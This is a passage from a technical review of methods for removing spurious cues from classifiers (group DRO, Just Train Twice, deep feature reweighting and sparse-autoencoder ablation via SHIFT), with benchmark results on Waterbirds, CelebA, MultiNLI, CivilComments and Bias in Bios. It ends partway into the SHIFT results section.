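# Removing spurious cues from classifiers: feature ablation compared with group labels, changed data and plain probes

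## Spurious cues, groups and what each repair method needs

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a short text, to one of a few classes. To train a modern classifier, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the network's answers agree with the labels on a large set of examples. The network can reach that agreement by using different features of the input. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in the picture. A token shows where the scan was taken, which helps in training if some hospitals contributed more pneumonia cases than others, but may stop helping once the scans come from somewhere else.

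The token is a *spurious cue*, a property of the input that predicts the label in training but that the builders did not intend the classifier to use. The *intended signal* is the property they did intend it to use, in this case the state of the lungs. Researchers have tried to remove spurious cues by giving extra weight to the training examples on which the cue fails, by editing the data, and by finding and deleting whatever carries the cue in the network's internal activity. These methods need different kinds of information about the cue, and it is hard to judge how well one works without knowing how much information it was given.

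Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes a cue spurious. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, require that it have no causal relationship to the label. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead object to signals that are unintended, however well they predict the label. Intention seems the better test for social cues. Gender plainly has some influence on who becomes a nurse, and it will probably still predict the profession in next year's biographies, but an employer may have good reason to want a profession classifier that ignores it.

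### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. The spurious cue is the background, which is either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of the landbirds appear on land.

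A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue, and a *group label* is an annotation that tells which group an example belongs to. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, with these numbers of training images:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

(The four counts come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who list them against the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues give the 56 as waterbirds on land, which settles the order.)

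A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95 percent. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), lowers the average loss over the training examples, a numerical penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. The 240 images with misleading backgrounds have little effect on this average.

The non-matching images don't have much effect on average accuracy either. Suppose a classifier gets 97 percent of the matching images right and 60 percent of the others. With the training proportions, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60, or about 95 percent, which looks good. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here 60 percent.

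That assumes the classifier is 60 percent accurate on each mismatched group, but the two accuracies could differ. If it got 70 percent of the landbirds on water right and only 27 percent of the much rarer waterbirds on land, its accuracy on the two groups combined would still be 60 percent. This is the reason to work with all four groups instead of a single split into matching and mismatched images.

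In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, because at the training proportions the rare groups would have too few test images for a reliable estimate. The example classifier would get a plain average of 78.5 percent on that test set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the average back to about 95 percent. Le and colleagues average over the balanced test images without that correction, so their averages are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

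Worst-group accuracy is also defined in two ways. Most authors report the lowest group accuracy of whichever classifier they are scoring. Le and colleagues find the group on which the ERM classifier does worst and report accuracy on that same group after the repair. By this definition, a repair could raise accuracy on that group, push another group's accuracy below it, and still score well.

### The benchmarks

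Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. The cues in the other benchmarks come from data as people collected or wrote it, and they differ a good deal in strength.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity face images. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and gender is the spurious cue. Dark-haired men and women are about equally common, but blond women outnumber blond men by more than ten to one, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man. Gender therefore predicts hair color almost perfectly for men but very weakly for women.

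MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers often used a negation when they wrote contradictions, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a cue for that class. In Sagawa and colleagues' training split, about three quarters of the second sentences with one of these words are contradictions. Splitting each of the three labels by whether the second sentence contains a negation gives six groups. The smallest has 1,521 examples, in which the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first.

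CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the classifier must label as toxic or non-toxic. The cue is any mention of one of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. Based on counts reported by Kirichenko and colleagues, about 16 percent of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8 percent of the rest. The cue is therefore weak, and a classifier that labelled every comment mentioning an identity as toxic would be wrong on about 84 percent of them. Because a comment can mention several identities, the dataset's sixteen groups (eight identities, two labels) overlap.

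Each biography in *Bias in Bios* (2019) comes with the person's profession, which is the label, and gender, which is the cue. Marks and colleagues draw two sets from it. The *ambiguous set* contains only male professors and female nurses. The *balanced set*, used for testing, contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Unlike the other benchmarks, the ambiguous set has no *disambiguating data*, which are labelled examples in which the spurious cue and the intended signal point to different answers. The Waterbirds training set has 240 of them. On the ambiguous set, a perfect detector of gender would score exactly as well as a perfect detector of profession, so no procedure that uses only those biographies and their labels can find evidence for preferring one to the other. Something else has to determine the choice, perhaps a bias of the network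 towards some kinds of solution, or a person who knows what the task is.

Marks and colleagues argue that a spurious cue can predict the label perfectly outside a laboratory too, because examples of different classes sometimes come from different sources. A set of skin photographs used by Le and colleagues comes close to this. Nearly half of its benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant cases does. To find out how a classifier would treat a malignant lesion beside a patch, Le and colleagues had to paste patches into the photographs themselves.

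### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, layer after layer. The list at a given layer is a vector **x**, the network's *activations*, and its single entries are neurons. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on such activations. It computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability:

$$p(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

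Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights **w** and the offset b but does not change the underlying network.

Probes are used in two ways in this literature. A probe trained on gender labels can test whether gender can be read from the activations, though not whether anything downstream uses it. A probe can also be the classifier that needs repair. Marks and colleagues run each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, average the activations of its next-to-last layer over the words, and fit a probe to predict profession from that average.

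Single neurons tend to be hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to get around this by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts. In the usual design the encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is,

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_D) + \mathbf{b}_E\big),$$

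where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, and the decoder builds an approximation of the original vector from those values:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_D = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}_D.$$

The matrices W and the offsets **b** are what the SAE learns. Each column **v**ᵢ of W_D is a direction of length one. A *latent* is one entry of the dictionary, with its activation fᵢ(**x**) on a given input. (*Sparse Feature Circuits* prints the encoder without the ReLU. A purely linear encoder would almost never produce an exact zero, so this is probably a slip.)

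Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation,

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1,$$

and the penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one input. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues have 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, and at the main points between layers only some 50 to 110 of them are active at a time on average. None of this takes labels. Their SAEs learned from about two billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of general text. A person then interprets a latent by looking at the passages on which it is most active. One of theirs responds to "nurse" and "RN".

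The reconstruction is never exact, and for these SAEs the error term ε(**x**) = **x** − **x̂** accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

*Ablation* means setting a latent, a neuron or a direction to zero or to its mean, so that later computation cannot use it. Zero-ablating latent j while leaving the error term in place changes the activations to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_j,$$

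and all later layers, or the probe, then work from **x**′. In two dimensions, if the latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its activation on some biography is 5, the ablation subtracts (3, 4) from the activations of that biography. On a biography where the latent is silent it subtracts nothing. Mean-ablation subtracts only the amount by which the latent exceeds its average, so that the latent has the same value on every input and carries no information about any of them.

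Other latents or the error term may also carry the cue, so ablating one latent may not remove the cue. The dictionary has far more directions than the activations have dimensions, so its directions overlap, and **x**′ usually keeps a component along **v**ⱼ from neighbouring directions. *Concept erasure* instead removes from the activations the directions that a linear probe can use to predict a labelled concept. It does this on every input, whether or not a latent is active.

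### What each repair consumes

Group labels are the most expensive requirement in some settings and nearly free in others. *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes that annotating a whole training set by group can be extremely expensive. But MultiNLI examples can be grouped by searching for four words, and the creators of Waterbirds already know the background of each image because they pasted the birds onto it. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains to lower the loss of the worst group, needs a group label for every training example but not for the inputs the trained model classifies.

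Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong, so it needs no group labels for training. But as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, nearly every method in this literature uses a group-labelled validation set, a separate set of examples for choosing settings such as the strength of the extra weight. Le and colleagues are therefore too generous when they count methods of this type among those that need no group labels at all. Kirichenko and colleagues' own method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses the same validation set and also retrains the network's last layer on a group-balanced part of it. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, unlike the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a skewed one.

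Editing the data requires someone who knows the spurious cue and can change it without changing the rest of the example. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of training examples with one property changed, such as a biography with its pronouns swapped. For photographs, the editor needs a mask that separates the object from its background.

Labels for the cue alone are easier to obtain than group labels, because no example needs both a cue label and a class label. A probe for gender, for instance, can learn from texts that have nothing to do with nurses or professors, as long as they pass through the same network.

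In Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), the method of Marks and colleagues, a person ablates the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that they judge irrelevant to the task. SHIFT needs no labels beyond those in the original training set, but it does need a judge who understands what the classifier is for and an SAE for the network, which takes a lot of compute to train but little to reuse. A judge who decides that a latent concerns gender, and that gender should not count, is also supplying information about the cue, as group labels do one example at a time. The latents can also be chosen by ranking their measured effect on a classifier that predicts the cue, which requires labels for the cue instead of a judge.

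| Family of methods | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Edited data | Labels for the cue alone | Trained SAE and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | no | no | no |
| Group DRO | yes | yes, for tuning | no | no | no |
| JTT | no | yes, for tuning | no | no | no |
| DFR | no | yes, for retraining the last layer and for tuning | no | no | no |
| Deleting words, counterfactual augmentation | no | no | yes | no | no |
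| Concept erasure | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Ablating latents ranked by their effect on the cue | no | no | no | yes | SAE only |
| SHIFT | no | no | no | no | yes |

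## Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Group DRO (2019), Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) and deep feature reweighting (DFR, 2022) all counter a spurious cue by changing how much each labelled example counts in training. Unlike ablation, they don't require the user to find where the cue sits in the network. Their original benchmark figures are now out of date, but researchers still compare new repairs with these methods.

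### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average loss, to which rare groups contribute little, with the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, n_g for the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example.

One could train on whichever group is worst at the moment and switch when another group overtakes it. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight q_g for every group, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two steps:

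1. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its current loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

2. Adjust θ to lower the loss, with each example's contribution multiplied by the weight of its group.

The number η sets how fast the weights move. Suppose that η is 1, that the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights of 0.25, and that the network has learned to go by the background:

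| Group | Loss | Exponential of the loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.31 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.42 |

If the losses stayed the same, another update would give weights of 0.06, 0.06, 0.31 and 0.56. In real training, though, the network improves on the groups with large weights, so their losses fall. The extra bookkeeping changes the time for a pass over the data by less than 5 percent compared with ordinary training.

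This only works while some group still has a training loss worth lowering. A large network can fit all 4,795 Waterbirds images perfectly, including the rare ones, and then the worst-group loss is close to zero even though the network may still fail on new images from the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point with the usual settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent on CelebA, and on MultiNLI they had 66.4 and 65.7 percent. (Group DRO did help on Waterbirds, with 76.9 percent against 60.0.)

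Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalising large weights much more than usual (10,000 times more on Waterbirds). With the strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 84.6 percent on Waterbirds and 86.7 percent on CelebA, while ERM's fell to 21.3 and 37.8 percent. When a network can't fit every example, ERM minimises the average loss by getting rare examples wrong, while group DRO lowers the worst-group loss by making a few more errors on the common ones.

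Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the penalised Waterbirds model, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest, landbirds on land. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size. At C = 2, the best setting they found, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

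A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. In the same experiments, this came fairly close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0 percent against 91.4) and less close on CelebA (83.3 against 88.9). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 percent, worse than ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7. Fixed weights probably fail there because they keep emphasising the small groups after the network has fitted them. When a group's loss falls, group DRO shifts weight from that group to the others.

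### Just Train Twice

JTT replaces the training group labels with a guess about which examples need more weight. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes over the training set, T.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. They form the error set E.
3. Train another network from the start, with each example in E counted λ times and every other example once.

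The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Setting the upweighting factor λ to 1 gives ordinary training. T has to be limited because E would be empty if the network fitted the training set perfectly. The guess relies on the network learning the cue before the intended signal, so that its early mistakes are mostly on examples where the cue misleads.

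On Waterbirds this worked fairly well, with E containing 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5 percent). But the rates reported in *Just Train Twice* imply that E held about 260 images, and that more than half of them were waterbirds on water, for which the background gives the right answer. The paper suggests that the first network tends to get waterbirds wrong because they make up only 23 percent of the training set, counting both backgrounds.

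Removing these images from E lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. Replacing every image in E with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86 percent). So JTT seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups and classes, and it matters little which members of a group it picks.

Recomputing E too often during the second training lowers worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 77.1 percent with an update every 10 passes and 88.6 percent with an update every 50. A likely reason is that the second network gradually stops making the mistakes that pointed to the rare groups.

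JTT still needs group labels for choosing T, λ and ordinary settings such as the learning rate. The 86.7 percent on Waterbirds and 81.1 percent on CelebA come from settings chosen for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. With settings chosen for average accuracy, JTT reached only 62.5 and 40.6 percent, lower than an ERM classifier tuned with group labels (72.6 and 47.2 percent).

### Deep feature reweighting

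Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that ERM classifiers already recognise the birds but give the background too much weight. To check, they took a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images and tested it on birds on plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on such images.

If the network already has the right features, it may be enough to change how the last layer weights them. DFR does this as follows:

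1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer, run the group-labelled validation examples through the rest, and record the activations.
3. Keep all validation examples from the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to these activations by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.
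5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

In the balanced subset, the background doesn't predict the kind of bird, so putting weight on it doesn't help the logistic regression classify the birds. When Le and colleagues repeated the procedure on Waterbirds, about 65 percent of the last-layer weights were zero. The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues held out half of the validation set to choose it, then refit the regression on the whole set.

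DFR trains a linear probe on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled examples should train on them instead of using them only to compare hyperparameter settings.

### The benchmark results

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks. The image classifiers start from ResNet-50, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the text classifiers start from BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then mean accuracy, in percent. The mean weights each group by its share of the training data.

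| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

All three methods improve worst-group accuracy by a wide margin but reduce mean accuracy. The largest drop is about seven points, for JTT on CelebA. JTT also has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the three on every benchmark, though by less than a point on CivilComments. This is unsurprising because it uses group labels the least.

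The order of group DRO and DFR is less certain. The ERM and DFR figures are averages over five runs, but the JTT and group DRO figures match those in *Just Train Twice* and have no error bars. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) reran group DRO with three random seeds and got 89.2, 88.5, 76.6 and 69.1 percent on the worst groups. The two sets of group DRO results differ by up to two points, so group DRO and DFR look tied on three benchmarks, with group DRO perhaps ahead on MultiNLI.

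CivilComments is weaker evidence about spurious cues than the other datasets. Group DRO can't handle its overlapping groups, so the researchers used four separate ones, made up of toxic and non-toxic comments, each split by whether they mention any of the identities. *Just Train Twice* also reports that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no information about the cue, does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

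Kirichenko and colleagues also list a simple baseline, ERM on a random subset of the training data with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, the subset has 224 images. The classifier trained on it still had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent.

### Group methods mostly change the last layer

A network can hardly learn to recognise birds from 224 photographs, so most of what it had learned must have come from ImageNet. To see what the group methods contribute to a network's features, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained networks with ERM and with several group methods, then replaced each network's last layer using DFR. If group DRO had produced better features, its networks should still have outperformed the ERM networks.

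On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8 percent to 91.1 percent, while group DRO's went from 90.6 percent to 90 percent. On the other image and text datasets, too, no group method beat ERM by more than one or two points after every network's last layer was retrained.

Retraining the last layer also barely improved the best group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. The exception was a set of satellite images, where the validation images came from later years than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by learning better weights for the features in the last layer. Early stopping and strong penalties seem to work the same way. They raise the worst-group accuracy of the original classifier but do little to improve its features.

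Retraining the last layer to classify the birds stops the output from depending on the background but leaves information about the background in the activations. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the background from the activations of an ERM network, its worst-group accuracy was about 91 percent. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the general point that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that the earlier layers have become insensitive to the spurious cue.

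These results bear directly on repairs that edit features. Suppose the last layer computes the score **w**·**x** + b, and someone removes a direction **v** of length one from the activations of every input. Then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}\big) = \big(\mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}\big)\cdot\mathbf{x}.$$

Removing a direction from the activations just before a linear classifier gives exactly the same scores as leaving the activations alone and changing the classifier's weights. The edit is therefore one way of choosing a last layer, while DFR searches over all last layers. With enough balanced data, there is little reason to expect the edit to do better than DFR.

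Ablating an SAE latent is slightly different. It lowers the score by f_j(**x**)(**w**·**v**_j), and because the latent is inactive on many inputs, no single change of weights reproduces the effect on every input. An edit in an earlier layer differs more, because later layers compute new features from the edited activations. Feature editing could therefore still do something that last-layer retraining can't, but showing this would take an experiment that compares it with DFR on the same network. Beating ERM wouldn't be enough, because retraining the last layer alone gains more than twenty points on Waterbirds.

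Feature editing could help more where single neurons mix the cue with the intended signal. Le and colleagues found that some neurons that kept large weights after DFR on their skin photographs responded to the lesion when it was alone, but to the coloured patch when there was one. A last layer can only scale such a neuron's whole output. Their evidence is a few activation maps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

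Waterbirds is also a weak basis for general conclusions, because a network can do well on it without having been trained on it. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fitted only a new last layer to the balanced Waterbirds validation images, and reached 88.2 percent. ConvNeXt, a larger image network, reached 94 percent in the same way, and training it on Waterbirds added only 0.3 points. ConvNeXt's earlier training data already included many of the same bird species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On CelebA, training on the task's own images did improve the features, raising the best result from 88.3 to 92.2 percent.

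### How few group labels are enough

DFR and JTT use the standard validation sets, which have about 1,200 images for Waterbirds and nearly 20,000 for CelebA. Nam and colleagues asked how far one could get with fewer. Their method, Spread Spurious Attribute, uses the labelled examples to guess the cue in the rest:

1. Train a network to predict the cue (the background, say) from the few group-labelled examples, and also from its own confident guesses on unlabelled training examples.
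2. Use this network to guess the cue for every training example, which puts each example in a presumed group.
3. Run group DRO on the presumed groups, with the true group labels kept for tuning.

Confident guesses come mostly from the common groups, so the network could end up training on even fewer rare examples than before. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group so that all groups supply about the same number of examples. In one CelebA experiment, this raised the share of blond men among the examples used from 0.7 to 29.5 percent.

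With the full validation sets, the method had worst-group accuracies of 89.0 percent on Waterbirds, 89.8 on CelebA, 76.6 on MultiNLI and 69.9 on CivilComments, about the same as group DRO trained on true group labels for every example. With only 5 percent of the validation sets, it reached 87.1, 86.7, 76.5 and 69.5 percent. For CelebA, that was 993 labelled faces, only 8 of them blond men. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, it reached 88.9 percent, and the network that predicted the background was trained on only 58 labelled images, including 6 from the rarest group.

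The guesses don't have to be very accurate. In the CelebA runs with 993 labels, the network recognised only about three quarters of the blond men as men. Using so few labels only for tuning is riskier. JTT still did well with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set but fell to 76.0 percent with a twentieth.

A repair meant to reduce the need for group labels therefore has to compete with a fairly strong alternative. On these benchmarks, labelling the groups may take an afternoon, provided the builders know what the cue is and the training set has some examples where the cue fails to predict the class.

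### Where these baselines stand in 2026

Recent papers still use the three methods as reference points. *Corner Cases* (2025), which introduces a dataset about the size and position of objects, describes DFR and JTT as state-of-the-art methods for group robustness. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares a new method with all three on Waterbirds, CelebA and skin photographs. It still uses ResNet-50.

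How to read the figures depends a good deal on the backbone, the network beneath the last layer. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) keeps ResNet-50 and BERT for its main experiments because earlier work used them, and adds Waterbirds runs with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues had already reached 97.2 percent on Waterbirds and 92.2 percent on CelebA using only ERM and DFR on ConvNeXt, and both figures are higher than any worst-group accuracy for the same benchmark in the table above. A new repair that reaches 95 percent on Waterbirds with a modern backbone may therefore be worse than DFR on that backbone. *$A^2$* (2026) avoids this problem by running DFR on the same vision transformer as its own method.

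The most critical re-evaluation, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), tested group DRO and DFR with little training data and a very strong cue. It also kept the cue in the validation set, which therefore had very few examples from the rare groups. Most earlier tests had plenty of these examples in their validation sets, which Delzer and Bender consider unrealistic for fields such as medicine.

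Under these conditions, methods that start from an explanation of the classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent of them adds counterfactual training images. Choosing settings also became unreliable, because worst-group accuracy measured on a few images is mostly noise. The comparison calls for some caution because Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, and because the study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the cue, whereas Sagawa and colleagues use it from the start of training.

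The concern about rare groups still seems right. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a handful of minority examples can't represent the variety within their group, however heavily they are weighted. Having several cues makes this worse because it splits the data into more groups. Three binary cues and two classes already give sixteen.

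### When the cue predicts the label perfectly

As the cue gets stronger, the rare groups shrink, and some eventually become empty. If only one group is empty, the data may still contain evidence against the cue. In the skin photographs, the only empty group is malignant images with a patch, and a classifier that used only the patch would misclassify the many benign images without one.

Group DRO can still do badly when a group has no training examples, because that group has no loss and never enters the maximum. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports an experiment that removed one of the four groups from the Waterbirds training set. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 59.7 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for ERM. The paper's proposed method reached 83.0 percent, so the remaining three groups held enough information for a much better classifier.

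The validation set had no malignant images with patches, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into 60 malignant images to use DFR. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch then rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy on benign images without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 percent. Le and colleagues count this as a gain of 21 points in worst-group accuracy because they follow the group that was worst under ERM. The more common definition compares the lowest group accuracy before and after, which gives a gain of 13 points.

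In the ambiguous set from *Bias in Bios*, both of the groups that could separate gender from profession are empty. A detector of gender fits the remaining two as well as a detector of profession does, so for group DRO either one gives

$$\max_{g:\,n_g > 0} L_g \approx 0,$$

which is as low as the objective can go. Other group weights wouldn't help, because any weighted average of two losses near zero is also near zero. The group labels don't even add information here. Anyone who knows that a biography in this set belongs to a professor already knows that it belongs to a male professor.

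JTT has no counterexamples to upweight either, because its error set comes from a training set that contains only male professors and female nurses. Some of the errors might be biographies in which gender is hard to make out. Extra weight on those could by luck push the second network towards profession, but it could just as well push it towards subtler signs of gender. Spread Spurious Attribute also fails, because even perfect guesses about the cue would leave the groups of female professors and male nurses empty.

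DFR fails if it has to draw its balanced subset from such a training set, because it takes the same number of examples from every group and the smallest group is empty. It may still work with a separate balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent on birds against a grey background, so the network had learned good features for birds and gave them too little weight.

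That network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom half was the intended signal, and in training the digit always agreed with it. The networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0 percent. A new last layer, fitted to balanced data, recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed another handwritten digit or a piece of clothing. Accuracy was much lower when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. In that case the network had probably not learned the intended signal well enough for any last layer to use.

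## The SHIFT experiment on professional biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the ambiguous set from *Bias in Bios*, which contains no counterexamples for group reweighting to use. Their 2024 preprint used only Pythia-70M, and the ICLR 2025 version added a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B.

### The probe and the four steps

Marks and colleagues fitted the linear probe on Pythia-70M in a single pass over the ambiguous set, with male professors labelled 0 and female nurses labelled 1. They chose the next-to-last layer based on accuracy on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set, as someone with no other data would have to.

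SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Measure how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, and keep the latents with the largest effects. These form the *circuit*.
2. Inspect every latent in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the ambiguous set with the ablations in place.

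The first step covers latents from many parts of the network. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) count 16 SAEs in the original experiment: one at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, and three at each of the next five layers.

A latent's effect is the change in the loss on a biography x when the latent's activation f_j is set to zero:

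$$\mathrm{IE}_j(x) = m(x \mid f_j = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

C(y | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9 with the latent and 0.6 without it, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4.

Rerunning the network for each of several hundred thousand latents would take far too long. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effect from the slope of the loss with respect to the latent's activation. They average this slope over ten evenly spaced points between zero and the actual activation, then multiply by the size of the change:

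$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_j(x) = -f_j \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\right|_{\alpha f_j}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \dots,\, 0.9\}$$

They sum the estimates over the words of a biography, average over biographies, and keep every latent whose average has an absolute value above 0.1. On Pythia-70M, this leaves 67 latents.

In the second step, they looked at the passages of general text that most activated each latent and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. Many of the 67 latents detect gendered pronouns or names. One responds to words about women in biographies and makes the language model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". They judged 55 latents irrelevant and kept 12, including one for nursing and one for passages about science and academia.

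Marks and colleagues did the judging themselves, and they had built the ambiguous set around gender. The experiment therefore doesn't test their claim that SHIFT can remove a cue nobody knew about beforehand. An outsider would probably have noticed the pronouns, though a less familiar cue might be harder to spot.

Step 4 retrains only the probe, using the same biographies. Gender still predicts the label perfectly in them, so the new probe could have learned to use gender again if the ablations had left enough gender information in the activations. Step 4 therefore also tests how thoroughly step 3 removed that information.

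### Results on Pythia-70M

All accuracies are percentages measured on the balanced set. The gender column gives the percentage of biographies for which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50.

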